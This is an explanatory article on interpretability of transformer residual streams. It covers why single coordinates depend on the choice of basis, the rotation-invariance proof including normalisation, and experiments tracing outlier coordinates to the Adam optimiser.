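# Labelling single coordinates of the residual stream, and when to explain by category instead

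## The residual stream, its coordinates and the levels at which it is explained

The residual stream is the vector, or list of numbers, that carries information from layer to layer inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models. The model keeps one such vector for each token (a word or part of a word) of its input, and each layer reads these numbers and adds to them.

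Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks, and researchers can start by labelling the residual stream one entry at a time. For example, a researcher collects the texts on which an entry's value is highest, notices that they all mention animals, and labels the entry "animals". But the transformer's design gives no single entry its own role. One can mix all the entries together in a suitable way, adjust the model's weights to match, and get a model with exactly the same outputs in which that entry holds something else.

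In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) compared ordinary language models, which predict text from left to right, with versions further trained into masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden words anywhere in a sequence. As part of this, they took single entries of the residual stream in the lowest five layers and labelled each one from the inputs that activated it most strongly. They reasoned that individual entries depend on the choice of basis, so they interpreted the labels only in aggregate, by category. Whether that caution is right depends partly on geometry and partly on what training does to a model.

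### One token's path through a transformer

Suppose the model has to predict the next word after "An owl is a". The steps below follow the last token, "a", using a simplified version of the notation in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024).

The model first looks up the token in its embedding matrix, a table with one row of *d* numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The token's row, *x*, is the starting value of the residual stream at this position.

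An attention block then moves information between positions, using several heads that work in parallel. Each head compares the current vector *x* with the vector *y* at every position up to and including the current one. For each comparison, it computes a query *xQ* and a key *yK*, takes their dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries), and scales the result to get a score. It then converts the scores into weights that sum to one. The head also multiplies each *y* by two more matrices, *V* and *O*, and adds up the results in proportion to the weights. The block adds the output of all its heads to *x*, so information from the position of "owl" can reach the position of "a".

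Next comes a feed-forward block, also called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately:

new *x* = *x* + *g*(*xA*)*B*

The matrix *A* turns the *d* entries of *x* into a longer list, and the function *g* acts on each number in that list separately. A simple choice of *g* is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The matrix *B* then brings the list back to *d* entries, and the block adds the result to the stream. Modern models also normalise the vector before each block, which keeps its size in a steady range.

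Attention and feed-forward blocks alternate through all the layers. An unembedding matrix *U* then converts the last state of the stream, *x*, into logits *xU*, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. After "An owl is a", a competent model should give "bird" a high score.

Each block only adds to the stream, so the stream at any depth equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier blocks. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all the layers communicate through it. The stream is small relative to the number of hidden units that communicate through it. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, but a single feed-forward block typically has four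 times as many hidden units. By their count, at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, there are about 100 times as many hidden units before that point as there are entries in the stream, and about as many again after it.

*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that addition does not make the whole model linear. If a researcher adds a vector *v* to the stream halfway through the model, the final state does not just shift by *v*, because every later block receives a different input and passes it through normalisation and functions such as *g*. The architecture therefore does not guarantee that pushing the stream in a certain direction produces a certain behaviour, so a claim that it does needs experimental evidence.

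### Coordinates and MLP neurons

Two different objects in this picture go by the name "neuron", and much confusion in the literature comes from that.

"Neuron" can mean an entry of the longer list *g*(*xA*) inside a feed-forward block, or an entry of the residual stream *x* itself, in the basis that the model's weight files use. The first kind, an MLP neuron, has its own input weights (a column of *A*) and its own output vector (a row of *B*), and the function *g* acts on it separately from the other entries. "Coordinate" is a clearer word for the second kind. No function acts on a coordinate individually between blocks, and the matrices that read the stream can combine it with all the other coordinates in any proportion.

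Ferrando and colleagues use "neuron" only for values that have passed through an elementwise nonlinearity like *g*, and call everything else a "unit" or "dimension". But Kong and colleagues define a neuron as a single scalar coordinate in the residual stream, and *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for each axis of a model's hidden representation. "Neuron 847 responds to animals" can therefore be a claim about the output of a nonlinearity or about a coordinate of the residual stream, and evidence for one claim does not support the other.

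### Basis, direction and rotation

If a residual stream had only two entries, each of its states could be drawn as an arrow from the centre of a sheet of paper. With the usual horizontal and vertical axes, the state (3, 4) is an arrow of length 5 that ends three units to the right and four units up.

If we now turn the axes until the first one lies along the arrow, without moving the arrow, its coordinates become (5, 0). Both coordinates have changed because they depend on the axes as well as the arrow. The arrow's length is still 5, and its angle with any other arrow on the sheet is also unchanged, because lengths and angles don't depend on which way the axes point. The set of axes is called the basis, and a change of axes that preserves all lengths and angles is called a rotation. (Strictly, this definition also includes reflections, which make no difference to the argument.)

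A direction is a vector of length 1, and its dot product with a state measures how much of that direction the state contains. Reading a coordinate is the special case in which the direction lies along an axis. A stream with 4,096 entries has 4,096 axes but infinitely many directions, and someone who labels coordinates searches only the axes.

Sometimes there is a good reason to look for meaning in single coordinates. Applying ReLU to the coordinates of the arrow (3, −4) sets the negative entry to zero and gives (3, 0), an arrow of length 3. In a basis whose first axis lies along the arrow, the same arrow is (5, 0), and ReLU leaves it unchanged. The result depends on the axes, so applying ReLU at this point in a network makes one basis different from all the others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a basis privileged when something in the architecture,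 such as an activation function, makes its axes special and may encourage meaningful properties to line up with them. The paper adds that a privileged basis doesn't guarantee this alignment. It is only the minimum condition for asking whether a single axis has a meaning.

MLP neurons meet that condition because *g* acts on each of them separately, but the residual stream does not meet it, at least in theory. In their 2021 framework, Elhage and colleagues listed tokens, attention patterns and MLP activations as having a privileged basis, and the residual stream and attention's queries, keys and values as lacking one. They concluded that it makes little sense to look at the "neurons" of the residual stream.

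That conclusion is based only on the architecture. Training could still favor one basis even though the architecture does not, because a training algorithm adjusts weights expressed in a particular set of coordinates.

### Features, polysemanticity and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this word is plural" or "this text is about animals". Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition, but Elhage and colleagues offer several working ones in their toy-model paper. Researchers commonly assume that each feature has its own direction, and that the state of the stream is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. The usual example is from word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus that for "man", plus that for "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". This assumption doesn't require the directions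 to be axes, so a feature for animals could contribute a little to every coordinate.

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things. It might, for instance, take high values on recipes, Portuguese surnames and closing brackets. The toy-model paper notes that clean, single-feature neurons seem to be rare in large language models. De Varda and colleagues point out that polysemanticity does not imply that single axes mean nothing. A unit can respond to many things and still favour some information more than a random mixture of all the units would.

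The leading explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in very small networks. When the features were usually all present, a network trained to store five features in two dimensions kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely present, such networks stored extra features, with some interference between them. Superposition can occur with or without a privileged basis. If a stream holds more features than it has coordinates, no choice of axes can give every feature its own axis.

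### Levels of explanation

"The model represents animals" is too vague to test. It can stand for several more exact claims, which need different evidence.

The most specific explanation labels a single coordinate, as in the invented example "coordinate 847 means animals". If the label is correct, that coordinate should take unusual values on animal words. If the label describes a function as well as a correlation, changing the coordinate should also change how the model handles text about animals.

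A claim can also name many coordinates at once. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) define a concept as a set of coordinates whose signs tend to agree across the words for that concept. For each of 175 concepts, including animals, they chose 50 example tokens and scored every coordinate by how well its sign separates those tokens from the rest of the vocabulary. The set contains the coordinates that score at least 0.75. A new token counts as an animal word to the extent that its signs match the pattern expected for the animal set. The set is still a list of particular coordinates, although none of them has to mean "animal" by itself.

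Saying "this direction means animals" describes the direction without listing its coordinates. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes earlier research that represents "is animal" as a vector with a direction and a fixed magnitude. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) also uses animals as its example, in which an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. If such a hierarchy is read functionally, moving the stream from "bird" towards "fish" should change which kind of animal the model represents without changing the probability that it is an animal. A researcher can test this without knowing which coordinates the direction involves.

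A category-level claim relates a class of inputs to a class of outputs and need not mention the inside of the stream. For example, animal words as a group raise the logits of certain outputs, such as "fur" and "species", compared with other words.

The labels in Kong and colleagues are harder to classify. They report that 2,821 early-layer neurons in LLaMA responded strongly to descriptive adjectives and similar modifiers on a task where the model must identify which person in a short story is the indirect object. This claim is about a category and does not depend on any one label. But the figure is a count of units, and if those units are coordinates of the stream, a different basis would give different units to count. Combining many labels can average out mistakes in individual labels, but it does not by itself remove the dependence on the choice of basis.

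The question is which of these claims remain true when a trained model is rewritten in other coordinates that leave every output the same. A claim purely about inputs and outputs needs no change, and a direction can still be described with a new list of numbers. But a label on coordinate 847 may no longer be true, because the entry in that place is now a mixture of all the old ones.

Training might still make the stored coordinates special. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that a few coordinates in trained models take extreme values, which would not be expected if the basis were arbitrary. They tentatively attributed this to Adam, a widely used training algorithm. De Varda and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "special". An axis may recur across independently trained models, or it may match a property that people can name,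 such as grammatical number. An axis could recur without matching any such property, so evidence of recurrence does not justify a label.

Whether the coordinates are arbitrary also affects which methods are useful. If they are, studying them one by one is no more informative than studying random directions. But if they are partly special, methods that give the same result in every basis discard real information about the model.

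## Why rotating the residual stream changes every coordinate but not the output

The argument that the coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary comes from a single sentence in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage and colleagues, 2021). Every layer reads the stream through one weight matrix and writes to it through another, so one can rotate the stream and all the matrices that interact with it without changing the model's behaviour. Elhage and colleagues did not write out a proof, and they left normalisation to an appendix. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved the result for complete transformers, including normalisation, and called it computational invariance. They wanted to make models smaller, and engineers have since built several other compression methods on the theorem.

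### A rotation of two coordinates

In a residual stream with only two coordinates, the state could be *h* = (3, 1), and one column of the feed-forward matrix *A* could be the reading vector *w* = (1, −1). Their dot product is 3 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 2. This number is the only information about the state that the MLP neuron for that column receives.

If we rotate both vectors by 45 degrees, the state becomes (1.41, 2.83) and the reading vector becomes (1.41, 0). The dot product is 1.41 × 1.41 + 2.83 × 0, which is still 2. But the state's second coordinate is now the larger one, and the two contributions to the output have changed from 3 and −1 to 2 and 0.

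The difference matters to anyone who studies coordinates by setting them to zero. In the original basis, setting the first coordinate to zero changes the output from 2 to −1, and setting the second to zero changes it from 2 to 3. After the rotation, setting the first to zero changes the output from 2 to 0, and setting the second to zero has no effect, even though it is now the larger coordinate.

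Addition also works in the rotated basis. Suppose the state (3, 1) is the sum of an embedding, (2, 0), and a block's output, (1, 1). After rotation, these two vectors are (1.41, 1.41) and (0, 1.41), and they add up to (1.41, 2.83), the rotated state.

### From the embedding to the logits

In a stream with *d* coordinates, a rotation is described by a *d* × *d* matrix *R*, which turns a state *x* into *xR*. The transpose *R*ᵀ, which is *R* with its rows and columns exchanged, reverses the rotation, so *RR*ᵀ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. With 4,096 coordinates, one can choose about 8.4 million rotation angles independently.

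To rotate a model, one rewrites its weights once, in advance, by two rules:

- Each matrix that writes to the stream gets *R* on its right. The embedding matrix *E*, the attention output matrix *O* and the feed-forward output matrix *B* become *ER*, *OR* and *BR*.
- Each matrix that reads from the stream gets *R*ᵀ on its left. The matrices *Q*, *K*, *V*, *A* and the unembedding matrix *U* become *R*ᵀ*Q*, *R*ᵀ*K*, *R*ᵀ*V*, *R*ᵀ*A* and *R*ᵀ*U*.

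Wherever the original model has the state *x*, the rewritten model has *xR*, and both models produce the same logits. This is easiest to prove first without normalisation.

The original model starts by looking up a row *x* of *E*. The same row of *ER* is *xR*, so the claim holds at the start.

In the attention block, the rewritten model computes its query as (*xR*)(*R*ᵀ*Q*). *R* and *R*ᵀ cancel, which leaves the original query, *xQ*. The keys and values at every position are unchanged for the same reason. The attention weights are therefore the same, and each head forms the same weighted sum of values, *s*. The original head then writes *sO* to the stream, and the rewritten head writes the rotated version, *sOR*.

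The residual addition combines two vectors that have turned in the same way:

*xR* + *sOR* = (*x* + *sO*)*R*

We now call the sum *x*. The feed-forward block receives *xR* and computes (*xR*)(*R*ᵀ*A*) = *xA*. Every MLP neuron gets its original input, so *g* gives its original output. The matrix *BR* writes the result back to the stream in rotated form, so the new state is (*x* + *g*(*xA*)*B*)*R*.

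These steps repeat in every layer. At the top of the model, (*xR*)(*R*ᵀ*U*) = *xU*, so the logits are the same.

The rotation does not affect the softmax or the function *g* because it has already cancelled in their inputs. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes, the nonlinear operations inside the blocks do not need to be compatible with rotations. Rotary position embeddings, which encode a token's position by turning pairs of entries in its query and key, are also unaffected, since the queries and keys have not changed. If a model instead adds a position vector to the stream, that vector must be rotated along with the embeddings. A bias that a block adds to the stream must also be rotated, but a bias that it adds after reading from the stream stays unchanged.

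Rotating a single layer on its own would not work. *TopK-Guided* (2026) describes the problem as a chain. If one matrix takes a rotated input, the preceding layer has to supply it, which requires another compensating change, and so on. The chain ends because neighbouring weight matrices can absorb every rotation, so the rewritten model performs no extra operations when it runs.

All the layers must also share the same *R*, because the addition only works if both vectors are in the same basis. Ashkboos and colleagues wanted a different rotation for each block, so they had to insert an extra matrix into every residual connection to convert from one basis to the next. These matrices add a small amount of computation that can't be avoided by computing them in advance.

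The equality is mathematically exact, but computers round their results. Ashkboos and colleagues found that calculating the rotations in single precision affected the final accuracy, so they used double precision for that step.

### Normalisation

Real models normalise the state before each block reads it. Many recent ones, including the Llama family, use RMSNorm, which divides the state by the root mean square of its entries. In terms of the state's length |*x*|, the formula is:

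norm(*x*) = √*d* · *x* / |*x*|

A rotation does not change the length of *x*, so rotating before normalising gives the same result as rotating after, norm(*xR*) = norm(*x*)*R*. The *R* then cancels in the next reading matrix as before. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues (2026) show in *Privacy from Symmetry* that the equality remains exact with this constant, because the length is the same in both bases.

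But RMSNorm usually has a second part that depends on the basis. After the division, it multiplies each coordinate by a separate learned number, called a gain. Suppose the gains are 2 and 1 in the two-coordinate example. (We can skip the division by the length, which is the same throughout.) The gains turn the state (3, 1) into (6, 1), and the reading vector (1, −1) gives an output of 5. Rotating the state and the reading vector turns them into (1.41, 2.83) and (1.41, 0). If we leave the gains where they are, they turn the rotated state into (2.83, 2.83), and the output is 4 instead of 5.

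Folding the gains into the next matrix before rotating solves this. Multiplying the first coordinate of the state by 2 has the same effect as multiplying the first entry of the reading vector by 2. With the reading vector (2, −1) and no gains, the original state (3, 1) still gives 5. The rotated reading vector, (2.12, 0.71), also gives 5 with the rotated state. Folding the gains into a whole model means multiplying each row of *Q*, *K*, *V* and *A* by the gain of the matching coordinate, and doing the same to *U* with the gains of the last normalisation.

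If the gains stay in place, a rotation that mixes coordinates with different gains preserves the function only approximately. Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, attributes the size of the error to how much the gains differ. Yukhimchuk and colleagues avoided the problem by replacing each list of gains with a single number and training the model further.

Folding also requires that normalisation apply only to what a block reads, so *QuaRot* (2024) assumes a "pre-norm" transformer, in which the stream itself continues past each block unnormalised. If the gains multiplied the stream, they would also affect the part that goes directly to the next addition, where no reading matrix can absorb them.

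Older models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the entries before it divides. This subtraction does not commute with rotations. Subtracting the mean of 2 from (3, 1) gives (1, −1), and rotating the result gives (1.41, 0). Rotating first gives (1.41, 2.83), and subtracting its mean of 2.12 gives (−0.71, 0.71).

Mean subtraction singles out the all-ones direction, (1, 1, …, 1), by removing the part of a state that lies along it. But this direction is not a coordinate axis, since it involves every coordinate equally. Even if we leave the subtraction in place, it commutes with every rotation that fixes the all-ones direction, and these rotations can mix the coordinates freely in the remaining *d* − 1 dimensions.

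Ashkboos and colleagues removed this restriction. They subtracted the mean from the rows of the embedding matrix and from everything the blocks write, so that every state already has a mean of zero when it reaches the normalisation. They folded the gains into the reading matrices, and one can fold in any normalisation bias the same way. This leaves plain RMSNorm, so an ordinary LayerNorm model also has an equivalent version that one can rotate freely.

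Without normalisation, the symmetry would be much larger, because any invertible matrix *S* could replace *R*, with its inverse in the reading matrices. For example, doubling the first coordinate of the state (3, 1) gives (6, 1), and halving the first entry of the reading vector gives (0.5, −1), so the output would still be 2. But RMSNorm divides by the state's length, which has grown from 3.16 to 6.08, so the output falls from 0.63 to 0.33, ignoring the constant √*d*. A fixed correction elsewhere cannot undo this, because the same stretch changes the lengths of different states by different factors. The state (0, 1), for instance, keeps its length.

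Only rotations, with or without uniform scaling, avoid the problem, because they preserve all lengths or multiply them all by the same factor. *DOTResize* (2025) gets around this limit by splitting an invertible matrix into a rotation and a second factor. It passes only the rotation through the normalisation and applies the second factor afterwards.

### What a rotation preserves

Some quantities that interpretability researchers measure belong to the function and others belong to the basis.

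| Quantity | After rotating the whole model |
|---|---|
| Logits and output probabilities | Same |
| Attention weights and activations of MLP neurons | Same |
| Length of a state, and the distance or angle between two states | Same |
| Dot product of a state with a direction that turns with the model | Same |
| Effect of removing such a direction from the stream | Same |
| Value and sign of a particular coordinate | Different |
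| Ranking of coordinates by size | Different |
| Texts on which a particular coordinate is highest | Different |
| Number of entries at or near zero | Different |
| Effect of setting a particular coordinate to zero | Different |

A few rotations change the coordinates less than most do. One swaps coordinates 12 and 847, so the label "animals" is still correct but applies to the other coordinate. Another reverses the sign of a single coordinate (a reflection, which *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) also counts as a rotation). A rule like "positive values mean animals" then fails unless its sign is reversed too.

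Han took states from layer 12 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model with 896 coordinates, rotated them by increasing amounts, and compared the results with the originals. The squared difference between matching coordinates grew to about 700,000 at a full random rotation. Two measures that depend only on the dot products between states showed no difference, up to rounding error. The second result is guaranteed because rotation preserves dot products, but the first shows how different two descriptions of the same computation can look when compared coordinate by coordinate.

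Yukhimchuk and colleagues used the same contrast to protect privacy. A user sends hidden states instead of text to a server that runs the model, but the server can guess each token by comparing its state with the public embedding table. On the original models, the right token was among the server's ten best guesses more than 35% of the time. When the user applied a secret rotation and the server ran a matching rotated model, even attacks that tried to work out the rotation recovered at most 1.3% of tokens. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 0.4% after fine-tuning. The rotation doesn't change the function the model computes, so the increase presumably comes from the simplified gains. Yukhimchuk and colleagues caution that a rotation cannot hide lengths, distances, repeated tokens or attention scores from the server.

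Deleting coordinates shows how much the basis matters to an intervention. Ashkboos and colleagues first tried deleting the rows or columns with the smallest norm from the weight matrices in their stored form. Perplexity rose into the thousands after a few deletions. They then rotated the model so that its axes followed the directions in which the states vary most, and deleted the axes with the least variation. For LLaMA-2 7B, perplexity rose from 5.47 to 5.89 when they deleted 10% of the axes and to 8.12 when they deleted 30%. The comparison is good evidence that the effect of deletion depends on the basis. It does not show whether the stored axes are better or worse than random ones, because they chose the rotated axes to make deletion safe.

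Sparsity also depends on the basis. *La RoSA* (2025) merges a rotation into the weights, then sets small activations to zero in the rotated basis to save computation. Only the zeroing introduces an error, because the rotation doesn't change the output.

Rotation can also remove extreme values. For example, a suitable rotation turns the state (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4). Both have length 8, but only the first has an outlier. *GLF-Q* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of rotation to vision transformers before storing their numbers with only a few bits each, because one extreme coordinate would otherwise stretch the range those bits have to cover. An outlier coordinate therefore depends on the basis in which the model is stored, and another model with exactly the same outputs may not have one.

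### Why MLP neurons are different

The same trick fails inside a feed-forward block. Suppose a block has two MLP neurons with inputs (2, −2), and *g* is ReLU, so the activations are (2, 0). The neurons' basis would be arbitrary only if we could rotate the inputs, apply ReLU, rotate back and still get (2, 0). A rotation by 45 degrees turns the inputs into (2.83, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives (2, −2) instead of (2, 0), because the rotated inputs had no negative value for ReLU to remove.

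In the stream, the rotation always cancels before a nonlinearity acts, but inside a feed-forward block the nonlinearity *g* comes between the rotation and its reversal. They then cancel only if applying *g* before the rotation gives the same result as applying it after. Because *g* acts on each entry separately, this fails for nearly all rotations, though it holds for reordering the entries. If we swap the two inputs, apply ReLU and swap back, we get the correct result, (2, 0). With ReLU, we can also multiply a neuron's input by a positive number and divide its output by the same number without changing the result. Yukhimchuk and colleagues wanted to disguise the insides of the feed-forward blocks as well as the stream, but they could only shuffle the neurons there. The same limit applies to the gated blocks of Llama models, which multiply two lists of numbers entry by entry.

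If shuffling moves neuron 12 to position 3,000, the neuron still takes the same values on the same texts and has the same effect on the output, so its label can move with it. Rotating the residual stream also leaves the label valid, because the rotation changes the numbers in the neuron's input weights and output vector but not its activations on any text.

In a basic transformer, rotating a head's queries and keys together doesn't change the attention scores, because the scores depend only on their dot products. Rotary position embeddings rotate fixed pairs of entries, so a further rotation that mixes entries from different pairs generally changes the scores. Rotating the queries and keys together within each pair's plane preserves the scores. The architecture can therefore make a basis partly special, even though the same model's residual stream can still be rotated freely.

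Even so, Elhage and colleagues reported in 2021 that MLP neurons were hard to explain in practice. The main exceptions were about 5% of the way through the model, where neurons often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

### What the symmetry leaves open

The rotation argument proves that a model and its rotated copies give the same outputs, so someone who knew the model's output for every possible input still could not work out which basis its weights use. Han concludes from this that "the coordinates have no meaning" and only the function is determined, which goes further than the proof. Interpretability researchers also have the weights, and as Han points out, the weights of a released model fix one particular basis.

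The question "What does coordinate 847 respond to in this model?" therefore has a definite answer. A researcher can record the coordinate's values on a set of texts, and anyone using the same weights and texts will get the same values.

In a rotated copy, the original direction spreads over many coordinates, but its dot product with the state is the same on every text. If coordinate 847 tracked animals, this direction still does. However, because of the symmetry, there is no architectural reason to choose this direction.

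Training could still favour some bases, even though rotating the finished model doesn't change its output. The loss measures prediction errors and depends only on the outputs, so it is the same for every rotated copy. A penalty on the sum of the squared weights doesn't favour any basis either (once the gains are folded in), because a rotation leaves that sum unchanged. But training treats all bases alike only if two further conditions hold. The random starting weights must be as likely in one basis as in any other, and rotating the weights must rotate each update in the same way. Plain gradient descent on the weight matrices meets the second condition, because starting it from a rotated copy produces a rotated copy at every later step.

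Update rules that treat each weight separately, such as Adam, generally don't meet this condition. Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, make use of this by computing the updates in a rotated basis chosen during training. They report that their language models trained 1.3 to 1.35 times as efficiently as with AdamW, a variant of Adam. So the choice of basis can affect how a model learns even though it doesn't affect what the finished model computes.

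In their 2023 paper on privileged bases, Elhage and colleagues confidently ruled out both layer normalisation and rounding errors as causes of the unusual coordinates in trained models. Layer normalisation was a possible cause because each of its gains scales one stored coordinate during training, which could make training favour the stored basis. Folding the gains into the next matrix removes them only from the finished model.

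Rotating a model with unusual coordinates leaves its outputs the same and spreads the extreme values over other coordinates. Identical outputs after rotation therefore cannot show whether training favoured the stored basis. To test that, one has to compare the stored coordinates with random directions in the same model, or change the training procedure and see whether the unusual coordinates still appear.

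## What training experiments show about unusual coordinates

Researchers noticed unusual coordinates in transformers before anyone could explain them. *BERT Busters* (2021) describes training a 512-coordinate version of BERT, an early transformer that learns by filling in hidden words. After about 50,000 steps, roughly when the loss began to fall, the normalisation gains and biases began to drift from their starting values. One coordinate's gain and bias both ended up more than three standard deviations above the mean.

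In 2022, Tim Dettmers and colleagues described a similar effect in large language models they were trying to run with 8-bit numbers. Certain coordinates of the residual stream reached values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate.

If the basis were arbitrary, single coordinates should not have such large values. A feature along a random direction contributes only about 1/√*d* of its size to each coordinate, or about 1/36 when there are 1,280 coordinates. A very strong feature would make the whole vector longer, but it would not make one coordinate stand out. In their 2023 paper on privileged bases, Elhage and colleagues therefore asked why these large values lie along axes, which is a separate question from what they represent.

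They studied a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates. Following Dettmers, they counted a coordinate as an outlier dimension if its absolute value ever exceeded 6 on a test batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. A typical layer had 20 to 60 of them, or about 2% to 5% of its coordinates, and later layers had more than early ones.

### The kurtosis test

The threshold of 6 is arbitrary, so Elhage and colleagues also used kurtosis, which measures how much of a set of numbers' spread comes from a few extreme values. For a state *h* whose entries have the mean *μ*, it is:

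kurtosis = average of (*hᵢ* − *μ*)⁴ / [average of (*hᵢ* − *μ*)²]²

The fourth power gives large entries much more weight than the square does. If 1,279 entries come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the remaining entry is 20, the kurtosis is about 74, compared with about 3 without that entry.

In an arbitrary basis, the kurtosis should be 3. To draw a random direction in many dimensions, one draws each entry independently from the same normal distribution with mean 0, then scales the vector to length 1. In a basis with no special axes, each feature's direction should look like such a draw. The state is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength, so each coordinate is a sum of independent normal variables and is therefore normal too. If its variance is *σ*², its average fourth power is 3*σ*⁴, and dividing by (*σ*²)² gives a kurtosis of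 3, whatever the features' strengths.

A kurtosis well above 3 is therefore evidence of a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 does not prove that the basis is arbitrary. If every feature lined up with its own coordinate, and the strengths of the features on a given token happened to follow a normal distribution, the kurtosis would also be 3. Elhage and colleagues considered this unlikely because they expected most features to be absent from most tokens.

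A high kurtosis is also weak evidence about most of the coordinates, because a single one can produce it. In the example above, one entry raises the kurtosis from 3 to 74, and the other 1,279 are ordinary.

In the 200-million-parameter model, the kurtosis was far above 3 in the stored basis. As a control, Elhage and colleagues applied a fixed random rotation to the same states, and the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3.

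### Ruling out normalisation and rounding

Elhage and colleagues first suspected that outliers came from LayerNorm, the only operation in the model's forward computation that clearly depends on the basis. They trained a model whose LayerNorm did not subtract the mean and had one gain for the whole vector instead of one per coordinate. It performed as well as the original, and its kurtosis was, if anything, higher. Outliers can therefore arise without LayerNorm's dependence on the basis. The experiment did not test whether per-coordinate gains could produce them in other circumstances.

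The other possible cause was rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision and can lose a small number when adding it to a large one, so a model might benefit from keeping features of different sizes in different coordinates. To check the finished model, Elhage and colleagues rotated all the weights of the version with simplified normalisation, so that only rounding could change its loss. The average loss rose slightly from about 3.02, but by much less than it varies between training runs with different random starting weights. Rounding in the finished model therefore did not favour the stored basis, though rounding during training still could have.

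To test that, they trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in.

In the "shared rotation" model, every block's output passed through the same rotation before joining the stream, and the stream passed through the reverse rotation before any block read it. All the blocks therefore worked in one basis, while the stream carried their outputs in another. The model performed about as well as the baseline, and the kurtosis of its stream was almost exactly 3. But when Elhage and colleagues measured the vectors after the reverse rotation, just before the MLPs read them, they found heavy tails again. The outliers appeared in the basis of the blocks' weights, whereas rounding in the stream's additions should have produced them in the stream's own basis.

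In the "independent rotations" model, every read and every write used a different random rotation. This model also trained normally and had a stream kurtosis of about 3. The vectors entering the MLPs had only slightly heavy tails, mostly in early layers. A single block can apparently produce a small effect, but large outliers need many blocks using the same basis.

Both models learned as well as the baseline, so a transformer does not need outliers on the axes of its residual stream to perform well. Adam was the strongest remaining operation that depended on the basis. But none of these experiments replaced Adam, and Elhage and colleagues said an unidentified mechanism might still be involved.

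### How Adam breaks the symmetry

Gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, the list of numbers that gives the loss's sensitivity to each weight. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient, *m*, and one of its squared gradient, *v*. It then changes the weight by:

−*η* · *m* / (√*v* + *ε*)

Here *η* is the learning rate and *ε* is a small constant. The division gives weights with small gradients roughly the same step size as weights with large ones.

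Suppose an MLP neuron reads a stream with two coordinates through two weights, and the gradient is (5, 0) at every step. Adam divides each nonzero entry by its own typical size, so the step is proportional to (1, 0), ignoring *ε* and the minus sign. In a rotated copy of the model, the same gradient could be (3, 4), and Adam's step would be proportional to (1, 1). The correctly rotated step would be (0.6, 0.8). Adam's step is 41% longer and points in a slightly different direction, so the two copies no longer match after one update. Gradient descent would keep them matched, because it would move them by the same multiple of (5, 0) and (3, 4), which are the same vector in different axes.

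This explains how Adam can favour the stored basis, but not why a few coordinates become so large. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, derived an identity that helps with the second question. They use a slightly different kurtosis, which first averages each coordinate's squared values over many inputs. It is 1 if all coordinates are equally large and *d* if one coordinate holds everything. For *n* inputs, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1:

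*n*²*d* · kurtosis + squared overlaps between coordinates = squared dot products between inputs

An overlap is the product of two different coordinates, summed over all inputs. If two inputs both have the state (1.41, 0), the right-hand side is 16. The kurtosis is 2, so the first term on the left is also 16, and the overlaps are zero. A rotation by 45 degrees changes both states to (1, 1). The right-hand side is still 16, but the kurtosis is now 1, so the first term on the left is 8 and the overlaps contribute the other 8.

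A rotation can change how the total is divided between kurtosis and overlap, but not the total itself. Training increases the total if it makes the states of different inputs more similar, so either kurtosis or overlap has to grow. *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) argues that Adam is inefficient at building up overlap, so most of the growth goes into kurtosis. He and colleagues are more cautious, because the identity does not determine the split. They did find the predicted association in a model with 1.2 billion parameters, where the layer whose kurtosis peaked at over 1,000 was also the one in which the states of different inputs were most alike.

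The researchers also varied how strongly Adam rescales the gradient. A larger *ε* makes the step sizes more proportional to the gradients. Both a larger *ε* and a lower learning rate reduced outliers. In a model with 7 billion parameters, kurtosis averaged more than 600 across layers with the default *ε* of 10⁻⁸. Raising *ε* to 10⁻⁵ kept peak kurtosis below 10, but the model learned considerably more slowly.

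### Training without Adam

A more direct test is to change only the optimiser. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2025) did this with a 130-million-parameter GPT-2 model. It compared Adam with RMSProp, which keeps only the running average of squared gradients, and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which does no rescaling.

They also invented OrthoAdam, a rotated version of Adam. Before training, they draw a fixed random rotation for each set of weights. At every step, the optimiser rotates the gradient, computes Adam's running averages and the update in the rotated basis, and rotates the update back. It still rescales every entry separately, but the entries no longer correspond to coordinates of the stream.

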